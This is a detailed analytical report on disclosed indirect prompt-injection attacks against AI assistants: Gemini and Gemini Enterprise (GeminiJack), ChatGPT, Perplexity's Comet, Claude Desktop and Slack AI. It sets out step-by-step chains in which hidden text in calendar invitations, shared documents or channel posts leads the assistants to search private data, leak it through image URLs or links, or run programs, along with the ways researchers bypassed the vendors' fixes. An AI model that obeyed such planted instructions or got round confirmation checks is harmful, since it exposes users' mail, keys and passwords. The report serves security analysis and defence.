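Google had strengthened three defences after the 2025 study, and none of them stopped this attack. Its improved handling of suspicious links did not apply because the attack used no link. Its classifier for malicious instructions evidently failed to block the description. Google had also extended user confirmations to risky operations involving Workspace data, yet Gemini created the event without asking for confirmation. Perhaps Google did not consider it risky to add an event to the user's own calendar, since the user can delete it in seconds, but the event caused harm because other people could read it.

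It is unclear which version of these defences Miggo faced, because the press accounts do not date its tests. The tests may have come before or after the classifier improvement that Google confirmed to SafeBreach in November 2025. According to Android Authority, Eliyahu told BleepingComputer that attackers could still manipulate Gemini despite the changes Google made after SafeBreach's work. Google confirmed the finding, so there is little doubt that the attack worked, but the accounts give no number of attempts or success rate, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how reliably it did.

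Miggo used a few sentences of ordinary language to get past the defences that Google had deployed. This does not refute the prediction by Nassi and colleagues in their 2025 study that getting past their full set of proposed defences would take rare expertise, a cluster of processors and months of work. At least one of those proposed defences, a rule requiring confirmation before an agent uses a second tool, would have interrupted the attack. Gemini listed the events and then created one, so it would have had to ask before creating it.

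The other proposals would have done less:

- Keeping the agents' contexts separate is irrelevant when a single agent does everything.
- The simple filters would have found no offensive words or @ sign in a plainly worded request.
- The rule on outside data, as the researchers apply it, covers starting other agents, opening apps and saving to long-term memory. Creating an event is none of these.
- Working out the response with and without the outside data might have exposed the extra event, but the researchers do not count on this method against tool misuse.

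This exposes a weakness in Nassi and colleagues' estimate. They rely on all five defences against attacks that start other agents or apps, but only on the confirmation rule against tool misuse. Yet they give every class of attack the same scores for expertise, equipment and preparation time. For an attack like Miggo's, the months of work they expect would all go into getting past one confirmation request.

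That doesn't seem to need a cluster of processors. A user who has just asked whether Saturday is free might approve a new event called "free" without much thought, especially if the request showed the title and time but not the description. Yair had already got Gemini users to agree to actions they did not understand. Miggo's attack doesn't test the prediction about the full set, but it gives good reason to doubt the part about tool misuse.

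### Google's response and later findings

Google confirmed Miggo's findings and fixed the flaw before the disclosure. Android Authority reports that Google added new protections against this type of attack, but the published accounts do not describe them. Google may have retrained a classifier, required confirmation before Gemini creates an event, or limited what Gemini can write into a description. A retrained classifier might miss the same request if it were reworded, while a confirmation rule would apply regardless of wording.

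Google describes its general approach in the follow-up to its 2025 post on layered defences. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google generates synthetic training examples from newly discovered attacks and retrains its classifiers on them. This should help against variations on Miggo's payload, though harmless requests that use the same words will still be hard to distinguish from attacks. The summary also mentions fixed rules about which tools Gemini may use one after another. Such a rule could stop Gemini from creating an event straight after reading an outsider's invitation, but the summary does not say whether Google has one that does this.

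Google takes a similar approach in Workspace Studio, its product for building automated workflows. It lists a series of classifiers as the first layer of protection, followed by identity isolation, administrator controls with user confirmation, and protections that work while a workflow runs. The later layers can restrict an action even when the classifiers have accepted the text that led to it.

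Researchers do not appear to have published another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations since January 2026. The nearest later report, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026), covers Yair's attack through phone notifications. It came out in June 2026, but Yair did the work before Miggo's disclosure. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) explains that users approved actions unknowingly because the attacker put the real request in a language they could not read, or in a link that the voice assistant did not read aloud.

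## A shared document that steered company-wide search in Gemini Enterprise

The calendar attacks on Gemini relied on users asking about their schedules. When an assistant searches all of a company's files, an attacker can share a document to also reach people who ask about other subjects. The AI security firm Noma Security demonstrated this on Gemini Enterprise in 2025, in an attack it named GeminiJack, and published its report on 8 December, after Google had fixed the flaw.

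An organisation using Gemini Enterprise chooses in advance which data sources the assistant can search, such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs. The system then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries", according to Noma, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Employees don't have to say where to look, so a question about budgets can bring up an email, meeting or document written by somebody outside the company.

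The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud product that companies use to build their own search tools. At the time, Vertex AI Search shared language-model workflows with Gemini Enterprise.

### From a search for budgets to a stolen email

In Noma's main example, which SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes, an outsider shares a Google Doc about budgets without sending a notification. Nobody at the company has a reason to open it or even to know that it exists. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's description of the attack, which runs as follows:

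1. The attacker writes a normal-looking document about budgets, adds hidden instructions for Gemini, and shares it with someone at the company.
2. An employee searches Gemini Enterprise for something routine, such as budget plans for the fourth quarter.
3. Gemini retrieves matching items, including the attacker's document, and copies them into its context.
4. Gemini follows the hidden instructions and searches mail, calendar and files for sensitive terms such as "acquisition".
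5. Gemini puts an image in its answer, with the results of that search in the image's web address.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the results to the attacker's server.

According to SecurityWeek, the employee still got the information they had asked for, so they had little reason to suspect anything. An email or a calendar invitation could carry the same instructions.

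The employee starts one search, and the attacker's text makes Gemini run another. The attacker therefore needs words like "budget" to get the document retrieved in the first search, and words like "confidential" or "salary" to tell Gemini what to steal in the second. The attacker can choose both without inside knowledge. Ticong (2025) notes in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* that such general terms were enough to direct Gemini to sensitive material.

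### Writing a document that the search will find

Noma's attacker writes a document on a subject employees are likely to search for, in order to overcome the retrieval barrier that Chang and colleagues measured.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose a search system describes each text with only two numbers, one for how much it concerns budgets and one for how much it concerns stealing data. (Real systems use hundreds of numbers, which have no such neat meanings.) A question about budgets is (1, 0). A payload on its own might be (0.1, 1), and the same payload inside a document that is mostly about budgets might be (3, 1). Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

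- For the payload alone, it is 0.1 / √(0.1² + 1²), or about 0.10.
- For the document about budgets, it is 3 / √(3² + 1²), or about 0.95.

A genuine budget with no payload, at (3, 0), would score 1. The planted document therefore has to compete with the company's real budgets for the few places in the context. At a company with hundreds of budget files, a general document might never be retrieved. The attacker could choose a narrower subject with less competition, but then fewer employees would search for it. Sharing several documents on different subjects would improve the odds.

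Many retrieval systems also split documents into passages and rank each passage separately. Against such a system, the attacker would have to put the instructions close to the budget text, or the search might return that text without them.

Noma evidently solved these problems in its own tests, but the press accounts of its report leave out how many other documents the planted one competed with and how often it was retrieved. Retrieval would have been much easier in a test environment with few files than in a large company.

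### Whose files the assistant searches

Gemini ran the attacker's search with the permissions of the employee who had asked the question, according to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025). The attacker could share a document with the company but could not read its mail. Gemini searched the mail that the employee could read, which included at least their own.

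The data the attacker got would therefore depend on who searched. If an intern triggered the attack, Gemini could search only what the intern was allowed to read, while a finance director's search might expose salaries and takeover plans. The attacker can influence who triggers the attack by choosing the document's subject, because people who search for acquisition plans are often working on acquisitions.

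Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, told Expert Insights that an assistant like this becomes "a new high privilege access layer". That is a little misleading, since Gemini had no more access than the employee. It was dangerous because it could search all of that material within seconds and did so on a stranger's instructions.

Only employees with access to the planted document could set off the attack by searching, although Noma says that a search by "any employee" could do so. Gemini searches with each employee's own permissions, so a document shared with one person should appear only in that person's results. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes this narrower case, in which the attacker shares the document with the victim, who then runs the search.

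One document can still reach many employees, but only if the attacker shares it with a large group or gets it into a folder that many people can open. A colleague or a partner firm could do this more easily than a stranger, whose chances depend on the company's sharing rules. Emails and invitations reach fewer people, since each normally goes only to those the attacker names.

### An image that carries data out

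Gemini Enterprise could write its answers in HTML, the language of web pages. An HTML page contains only the web address of each picture, and the browser requests the picture from that address as soon as it displays the page. Marketers use this to find out who has opened an email, by including an invisible picture with a different address for each recipient.

An attacker can use the same mechanism to receive stolen data. The picture's address starts with the name of a server that the attacker controls, and Gemini adds the stolen text to the end. When the browser requests the picture, the server records the whole address, even if no picture exists there.

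Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, told TechFinitive in *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* that the leak was possible because Google "didn't filter HTML output". The mistake was avoidable, since Google had already addressed the problem elsewhere, according to its June 2025 description of Gemini's defences. *The Trifecta*, a September 2025 report by the security firm Tenable on three other Gemini flaws, also notes that Google filtered or restricted images and links in the Gemini assistant's responses. Google had apparently blocked this way of leaking data in one Gemini product but not in another.

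Filtering images is worth doing, but it blocks only one way for data to leak. Tenable got Gemini's browsing tool to send a user's saved information and location to an outside server. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* explains that the protections against leaks through images did not apply to that tool. Miggo's calendar attack leaked data through a new calendar event.

A company that wants some images to load, such as its own logo, may allow only those from a list of trusted addresses. Noma had already found that such a list could fail. In an attack called ForcedLeak, Levi and his colleagues put instructions into a web form that feeds sales enquiries into Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. When an employee asked Salesforce's Agentforce assistant about the enquiry, it added customers' email addresses to an image's web address. Willison's *ForcedLeak* notes that Salesforce already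 restricted where content could load from. However, one trusted domain had expired, so an attacker could take it over. Salesforce fixed the flaw by enforcing its list of trusted addresses and securing the domain again, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

### How much could leave at once

Noma recorded a video of the attack that shows information leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment after a search. Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description of its findings is accurate. That is good evidence that every step of the attack, from the planted document to the image request, worked on the real product.

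The claims about how much data the attack could take have much less support. Paganini writes that a single injection could take years of emails, a full calendar and entire document repositories, but Levi told TechNadu in *New AI-Native Threat* that Noma had extracted "lengthy emails" and had not verified the maximum amount.

A single search seems unlikely to leak years of mail. An employee who receives fifty 200-word emails a day gets 2.5 million words in a year of 250 working days. Gemini would have to find all that mail, fit it into its context and write it out in a web address. Retrieval normally copies only the best matches into the context, so a single answer would more likely leak a few emails or parts of documents.

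The total could still grow, because the document stays in place and can trigger the attack again each time somebody runs a matching search. Over months, an attacker might collect a great deal. Noma's estimate makes more sense if it refers to everything Gemini could reach, or to many searches added together, but the press accounts describe no test long enough to measure how much an attacker could collect over time.

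Ticong writes that "millions of users were affected" but gives no source. Even if millions of people had access to the product, that would mean only that an attacker could have targeted them. None of the reports names a company that lost data this way.

Noma also says that the attack triggered no traditional security tools. This is plausible, since the document contained no malware and nobody's password was stolen. Expert Insights points out that data loss prevention software would have encountered only an ordinary query and then an ordinary image request. But a company that lets its browsers contact only approved sites would have blocked that request. TechNadu recommends this restriction, though probably few companies limit office browsing so tightly.

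### Zero clicks, but one search

Most of the coverage calls GeminiJack a zero-click attack. SecurityWeek writes that it "did not require any user interaction", although its own example involves an employee searching for budgets. TechNadu more accurately says that the attack needed no interaction beyond a normal search.

The label does describe the rest of the attack well. The employee never has to open the planted document, approve an action or follow a link, and the image loads by itself. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the security firm Proofpoint as using a stricter term, "half-click", for webmail attacks in which the victim only has to open a malicious email. GeminiJack's victim doesn't have to open one, but does have to ask a question on the right subject.

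That condition makes GeminiJack less certain to reach a particular person than the calendar attacks were. A document about budgets takes effect only when someone asks about budgets, and some employees never do. On Nassi and colleagues' scale for user interaction, GeminiJack would probably score 1 (a rarer request) against a randomly chosen employee. Against a finance department that can open the document, it would score 2 (a frequent request), because somebody there is likely to ask about budgets on most days.

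### Google's changes to retrieval

Google took around half a year to fix the flaw. Noma says it found and reported the problem on 05/06/25, an ambiguous date that is probably why TechNadu gives 6 May and SC Media gives June. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google confirmed receipt in August, and SC Media reports that the two companies had resolved the issue by November. Paganini's claim that Google acted quickly is generous, though changing the design of a search system can take longer than adding a filter.

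According to the published accounts, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with the systems that index and retrieve data. It also separated the two products completely, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or retrieval features as Gemini Enterprise.

The separation makes it less likely that a flaw in one product will also affect the other. It would not by itself protect an employee who searches in Gemini Enterprise, because that product still has to read other people's documents to answer questions. That protection has to come from the changes to indexing and retrieval. Expert Insights reports that Google documented the fix in an advisory on 9 December, but Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. He did not know whether Google had cleaned the retrieved content, changed the rules for interpreting it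 or rebuilt the retrieval process.

How well the fix holds up against new attacks depends on which of these Google chose:

- If Google removes text that looks like instructions, an attacker can try different wording.
- If Google labels retrieved text as data, the model may not respect the label, as Ye and colleagues' tests showed.
- If Google prevents retrieved text from starting another search, a planted document could no longer make Gemini look through the employee's mail. It might still change the answer to the employee's question.
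- If Google filters images, the data can't leave in an image's address, but the assistant may still follow the planted instructions.

It is also unclear where any check takes place. According to Google Cloud's *Security overview*, Gemini Enterprise either ingests a company's connected data or uses federated search, which queries the other system when a user asks. Google could inspect ingested documents once, as it adds them to its index, but it would have to inspect federated search results while the employee waits for an answer.

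Noma's report says the fix "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion" in the retrieval process. Noma can confirm that its own attack stopped working, but it can't know that Google solved the core issue without knowing what Google changed. Google has also admitted that it can't solve indirect prompt injection once and for all, so the fix more likely made this kind of attack harder. Noma expects more attacks like it.

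Outsiders can't settle the question by comparing the old system with the new one, because Gemini Enterprise runs on Google's servers and the vulnerable version is gone. A customer could plant a test document in its own workspace, but if the attack failed, the customer would learn only that one payload no longer works, not whether a reworded one would. The product names have also changed since then. In April 2026, *Securing the Agentic Era* (Dooskin, 2026), a post by a Google employee, described the consolidation of Vertex AI into a new Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. This makes the December description harder to match to the current products, though it doesn't mean that Google has undone the separation.

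Companies control which sources they connect to Gemini. Elad Luz, head of research at Oasis Security, told TechFinitive that companies should review those connections and give agents access only when needed and for a limited time. If a company connects its shared files but not its mail, a planted document can't make Gemini search anyone's inbox. But employees can't search their mail through Gemini either, and searching everything in one place is much of the reason to buy the product.

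## Invitations and files read by assistants from other companies

Google made both the calendar and the assistant in the Gemini attacks, so it could change either one. But many people connect Google Calendar or Drive to another company's assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Google still decides who can put an invitation on the calendar or share a file, but the assistant's maker decides how the assistant reads the invitation or file and which actions, such as sending an email, need the user's approval.

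The user or their employer decides what to connect to the assistant, and that choice can create a danger that neither product had alone. EdisonWatch's *OpenEdison* recounts that the programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. A calendar may supply the untrusted content, a mailbox may supply the private data, and the assistant may provide a way to send it out.

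### A document that made ChatGPT search the user's Drive

In August 2025 the AI security firm Zenity published attacks on several workplace assistants under the name AgentFlayer. The attack that Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes used ChatGPT's connector to Google Drive to steal API keys, which are codes that give a program access to a service. It ran as follows:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a document, in tiny white letters.
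2. The user uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.
3. ChatGPT reads the hidden text, which claims that the request for a summary was a mistake and tells a story about a developer who needs API keys before a deadline.
4. ChatGPT searches the user's Google Drive and finds the keys.
5. ChatGPT puts an image in its answer, with the keys in the image's web address.
6. The user's browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the keys in the record of that request.

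The user had authorised the Drive connector earlier, and the attack needed no further click after the upload.

The researchers' first attempt failed at the fifth step. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT checked its address with an OpenAI service, which rejected the researchers' server. They found that ChatGPT accepted images stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An Azure customer can log every request for a stored file, including any text added to the end of its address, so the researchers put an ordinary picture there and read the keys in the log. OpenAI evidently checked where an address led but did too little to check the data in it. Anyone can rent space on Azure, so an address there may belong to an attacker.

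Zenity Labs calls this a "0click" attack, but the user in its example uploads the malicious file, which is more than the victims of the Gemini attacks had to do. Google's sharing rules need not be involved, because the user gives ChatGPT the file. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes a version that fits the name better, in which the attacker only shares the document. It stays in the victim's Drive until ChatGPT retrieves it while handling an ordinary request, such as summarizing a recent meeting. That version would depend on Google's sharing rules and, like GeminiJack, on whether the assistant retrieves the planted document. The evidence for the upload version is better, since Zenity Labs documents it step by step. A colleague could also combine the two routes by planting text in many shared documents and waiting for somebody to upload one.

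OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw, according to The Decoder. It then explained its checks on web addresses in a 2026 paper, which Embrace The Red discusses in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI acknowledges that small amounts of data can still leak through addresses that the checks allow. An API key is often only a few dozen characters long, so a small leak may be enough to expose one.

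OpenAI also introduced Lockdown Mode, which targets the last stage of such a theft by limiting the network requests ChatGPT can make (Willison, 2026).

### An invitation that needed the user's approval

On 12 September 2025, Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, posted a demonstration of a similar theft through a calendar. Two days earlier, OpenAI had given ChatGPT full support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data.

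SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* describes a calendar invitation attack in which the attacker needed only the victim's email address. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation. When the victim asked ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day, ChatGPT read the invitation, searched the victim's mailbox for sensitive information and emailed it to the attacker. A check on image addresses would not have stopped the attack, because the information left by email.

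The victim had to approve ChatGPT's actions, and the feature worked only in developer mode. Miyamura argues that approvals protect people poorly because "decision fatigue" leads them to click approve without thinking. He is probably right about a request to read a calendar, which looks routine. A request to email an unfamiliar address is easier to notice, and SecurityWeek doesn't mention any test of how many people would approve one.

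EdisonWatch also has software to promote. OpenEdison blocks an assistant from sending data out once it has handled both private data and untrusted content, and then notifies the user. The company admits that this currently "requires excessive human-in-the-loop intervention", so the remedy also relies heavily on the user.

Miyamura did not report the attack to OpenAI because he considered the weakness well known and not specific to ChatGPT. SecurityWeek includes no response from the company. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* considers the most effective fix to be changing the Google Calendar setting that controls whose invitations appear automatically.

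Once a user connects ChatGPT's built-in Google connectors, which are separate from the MCP feature, ChatGPT by default automatically determines when to use them. A question about the day's schedule can bring in an invitation even if the user hasn't selected the calendar as a source. Users can turn off this automatic use and select sources themselves.

### An invitation that led Comet to the user's files

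Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an assistant that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The assistant can open the calendar's web page, where the user is already signed in, so it doesn't need a calendar connector.

In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* (2026), the researchers sent an invitation from one Google account to another and asked Comet to accept it. The attack ran as follows:

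1. The attacker sends an invitation to a job interview. Its description begins with ordinary details, followed by many blank lines and then the payload.
2. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting.
3. Comet reads the whole description. The payload includes a fake button and a claim that the calendar's real "Yes" button is broken, in the format that Comet uses for its own internal reminders.
4. Comet opens the attacker's website in the background and finds more instructions, written in Hebrew and presented as a treasure hunt.
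5. A button on the website takes Comet to the files on the user's computer, where it searches the folders and opens a file of passwords.
6. Comet opens a web address that contains the passwords, which delivers them to the attacker's server.

The tests used dummy passwords and the real Comet browser. Comet did not ask the user to approve opening the files or sending their contents. In one run it displayed a warning after the data had been sent, and in another, which ran entirely in the background, it displayed none. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the whole attack took less than a minute, so even an attentive user would have had little time to stop it.

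Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision". Comet merges the user's request and the attacker's text into one plan, in which opening files seems to be part of accepting a meeting. The imitation reminder probably helped, since Ye and colleagues found that models rely heavily on the style of text. Like any attacker, the researchers could also test as many versions as they liked on their own accounts before sending one to a target. They say a payload refined this way works reliably on the first attempt, but give no success rate.

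Zenity Labs reported the attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and in January 2026 blocked the assistant from opening local files, regardless of instructions from the user or a web page. This kind of fix is strong because it is in the browser's code and doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. But Zenity Labs bypassed it within four days by writing the file address in a slightly different form. Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, reports a second bypass that used another form of address. Perplexity's rule was right, but it works only if the browser recognises every way of writing a file's address.

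### A calendar event that ran a program through Claude

In February 2026 the browser security firm LayerX reported an attack that could take over a user's computer. The attack involved Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, which accepts extensions that link Claude to online services or to the computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains that these extensions run with full access to the system, whereas browsers normally confine their extensions to a restricted environment.

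Researchers at LayerX asked Claude to check their latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". One event had a routine-sounding title and a description with plain instructions to download a program and run it. Claude read the event through a calendar connector, then carried out the instructions with Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. They report that Claude did not ask for confirmation. The attack needed no separate way to send data out, because a malicious program run this way could read the user's files and saved passwords and send them anywhere.

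This is a less clear-cut injection than the others, because the user asked Claude to act on the events. A programmer who keeps a to-do list in a calendar might want what Claude did. LayerX thinks a human assistant would have taken the request to mean sorting out the schedule. That interpretation is reasonable if someone else wrote the event. Calendars record who organised an event, so an assistant could act on the user's own entries and ask before acting on other people's. LayerX does not describe how the event got onto the calendar, so its demonstration shows what Claude did with the text but is little evidence of how easily an outsider could have delivered it.

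LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Under version 3.0, only attacks that need no action from the user can score 10. If the request to Claude counts as an action, the score falls to 9.6, which is still critical. LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions, but does not say how many of those users had connected both a calendar and a tool that runs commands.

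### Who is responsible for the combination

The companies divided the work differently in each case, which affected who could have stopped the attack:

| Case | How the text arrived | What caused the harm | Approval during the attack | Response of the assistant's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlayer | Upload by the user, or sharing in Drive | ChatGPT's Drive search and image display | None | OpenAI patched the specific flaw |
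| ChatGPT invitation | Google Calendar | ChatGPT's access to email | Manual approval of actions | None reported |
| Comet invitation | Google Calendar | Comet's access to local files | None | Perplexity blocked the access |
| Claude event | Google Calendar | A separate extension that runs commands | None, according to LayerX | Anthropic declined to make a fix |

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company argues that users choose which extensions to run and what to let them do. A spokesperson added that the user in LayerX's scenario would need to have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

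That would explain why LayerX saw no confirmation request. LayerX asks for informed consent "at minimum once" before calendar data reaches a tool that can run programs, and Anthropic answers that the user had already given permission, so the disagreement narrows to what that permission covered. Someone who lets Desktop Commander run without prompts has accepted that Claude may run commands on their behalf, but has probably not considered that anyone who can write to their calendar may be able to choose the commands.

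Anthropic recommends the same caution with extensions as with any third-party software. This is good advice for avoiding malicious extensions, but neither extension here was malicious. The calendar connector read events and Desktop Commander ran commands, as their makers intended. Claude combined them, and combining tools to complete a vague request is the main attraction of the product. Anthropic also distributes the extensions through its own marketplace with one-click installation. Anthropic therefore has a strong argument where the user turned off the prompts, but a weaker one where it treats the combination as the user's own doing.

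In July 2026 Willison described an attack in which Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude leaked a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links it found in fetched pages.

Keeping approval prompts on may not be enough either. Zenity says that an attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, worked even in its "ask before acting" mode. The attack started with a malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox, and ended with the theft of the victim's mail and access to their Drive. Zenity does not say in its overview what Claude asked the user to approve, so it is unclear whether the prompts were missing or just unhelpful.

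Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, wants a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool. A second attack on Comet shows how difficult that would be, because it involved a third company. In a companion report, Zenity Labs described using a calendar invitation to send Comet into the user's account with the password manager 1Password. 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed Comet in automatically. Comet then revealed a stored password and sent it to the attacker in a web address. In a longer version of the attack, Comet changed the account's main password and sent the attacker the details needed to take it over. Multi-factor authentication would have prevented the takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords.

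1Password concluded after three weeks that its product had no vulnerability and, according to Zenity, traced the root cause to Perplexity's browser. The injection did take effect in the browser, but 1Password's default settings determined how much the assistant could reach afterwards, and 1Password could change those settings without waiting for Perplexity.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, attributes the problem to the technology itself: "This is not a bug. It is an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems." He may be right about the model, but its maker is still responsible for limiting what it can reach. Perplexity blocked the original route to local files without first solving prompt injection.

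Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025 and promoted using Comet with 1Password, so the argument that users combine products at their own risk is especially weak in this case. Both companies added protections in response to the attack. 1Password let users turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users bar the assistant from particular websites. Zenity Labs considers the website block the strongest of Perplexity's measures and says it would have stopped the entire attack. When Zenity Labs published its report, users had to set up the block themselves, and 1Password still signed them in automatically by default.

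## A public channel that exposed private messages through Slack AI

On 20 August 2024, PromptArmor disclosed an attack on Slack AI. Slack makes both the chat service and the AI features that read it, so it controlled the search, the model and the display of answers. The attacker, who may be a colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, has an account in the victim's workspace and wants messages from private channels that this account can't open.

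### How a developer's key ended up in a link

In PromptArmor's example, a developer keeps an API key for a service called EldritchNexus in a private channel with no other members. The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts one message. The message begins with the name of the key, as if the key were about to follow, but continues with instructions for the assistant to reply with an error message and a link for signing in again. The link leads to the attacker's website, and the assistant is supposed to replace one word in the URL with the real key.

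Later the developer asks Slack AI for the EldritchNexus key. Slack AI finds both the developer's note and the attacker's post and copies them into its context. The model follows the instructions in the post, so the developer sees an error message and a link instead of the key. The link's address ends with the key. If the developer clicks the link, their browser requests that address and the attacker reads the key in the server's log.

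Slack AI could write links in Markdown, a formatting notation that lets a link's visible text differ from its address. A developer who hovered over the link would have seen an unfamiliar web address with their key at the end. PromptArmor did not test how many people would check. Because the victim has to click, this attack is less certain to work than GeminiJack or EchoLeak, which used images that loaded automatically. But someone who needs a key and gets a sign-in error from their company's chat software has little reason to be suspicious.

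### Why the attacker didn't need the private channel

Slack AI searched with the developer's permissions, which covered both messages. The attacker never opened the private channel. They only had to write a message that the developer's search would find, with a placeholder for the key that the model would fill in.

The payload in PromptArmor's demonstration named the key, but PromptArmor says an attacker doesn't need to know what people keep in their private channels. The search also returned other messages about API keys, and PromptArmor inferred from this that a payload might steal secrets without naming them. That is plausible, but the disclosure includes no test of it.

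A colleague would often know which services the developers use anyway. Naming the key also made retrieval easier than it was for GeminiJack's budget document, because perhaps only two or three messages mention a particular key.

### A citation to the victim's own message

Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's private channel. PromptArmor says this was an error, because an answer should cite every message that contributed to it. PromptArmor doesn't explain the error beyond saying that the citations seemed fairly random.

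The model probably chose the citation as it wrote the answer and attached it to the only fact the answer contained, the key from the developer's note. The rest of the answer looked like a notice from the software and did not seem to need a source. In PromptArmor's other demonstration, the answer contained no private data, and Slack AI did cite the attacker's post. Two answers are far too few to confirm this, and Slack has not published an explanation.

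Slack AI did not cite the attacker's message, which helped hide the attack. A developer who checked the citation it did give would have found their own note with the correct key, and nothing to suggest that a second message was involved.

The post was also hard to find by searching. It was not on the first page of results for the developer's question, and PromptArmor says a user might have had to scroll through several pages to reach it. A caption in the same disclosure, however, says the post did not appear in the results at all. Other people saw the channel only if they searched for it by name, and few employees keep track of every public channel in a large workspace.

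SC Media notes that using a public channel makes detection more likely, since any member can read it. An administrator who knew the address of the attacker's website could presumably find the post by searching for that address, unless the attacker had already deleted the post. Slack AI's answer might not be available as evidence, because Slack says it does not store search answers and that they disappear after the user leaves them.

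### Phishing in a manager's name

PromptArmor's second demonstration used the same kind of channel but did not involve a secret. The attacker's post named a person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI to summarise that person's messages for the day, it answered with a link to sign in again. The link led to the attacker's website, where a real attacker could host a fake sign-in page.

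This version requires less inside knowledge. The attacker has to know who works with whom, which a company's staff directory normally shows. People also ask about their manager's messages more predictably than they ask for a key. PromptArmor notes that an attacker could target an executive by naming one of their direct reports. A stolen password may also be worth more than a single key. But the victim has to click the link and type the password, and in this demonstration the citation linked to the attacker's channel.

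Slack later described the whole problem as phishing. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, it said that an attacker could trick a user "into sharing sensitive data by crafting a phishing link". That fits the second demonstration well but understates the first, in which the developer did not type anything into a false page because Slack AI had already put the key into the link.

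### Files from outside the workspace

On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the attack, Slack AI began to use files in its answers. According to Slack's help page from that time, Slack AI read most types of uploaded file but not images, spreadsheets or objects embedded in documents. The feature was on by default, and owners and administrators could restrict it.

PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, so its warning about hidden instructions in an outsider's PDF was an inference from how Slack AI had treated messages. The inference depends on several things that PromptArmor could not check:

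- Slack AI would have to read text that people can't see. This is likely, since software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores its colour.
- Slack AI would have to retrieve the file for a question that somebody actually asks.
- The model would have to obey a file as readily as it obeyed a message.

The AgentFlayer attack of 2025 makes the last of these more credible, because ChatGPT followed instructions in tiny white text in an uploaded document. But ChatGPT is a different product, and the user had asked about that document. In Slack, an outsider can't choose where an employee uploads the file. If it goes into a private channel with four members, only those four people can trigger the attack.

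SC Media asked Salesforce, which owns Slack, about attacks through files and got no answer. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of such attacks since then.

### Slack's rejection and its patch

Slack asked for more information the day after the report, and PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in the first video came from a public channel and that every member of a workspace can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior".

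The reply suggests that the citation misled Slack's reviewers too. In that video, the citation evidently pointed to the public channel, and the reviewers took this to mean that Slack AI had only repeated public information. PromptArmor was arguing that text from a public channel could control what Slack AI did with private information. Willison concluded at the time that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

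PromptArmor published its account the next day, six days after its first report. Nassi and colleagues gave Google more than five months before publishing. PromptArmor said users needed to know so they could turn off the relevant settings, and it praised Slack's security team for answering promptly. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products companies buy, so it benefited from the publicity.

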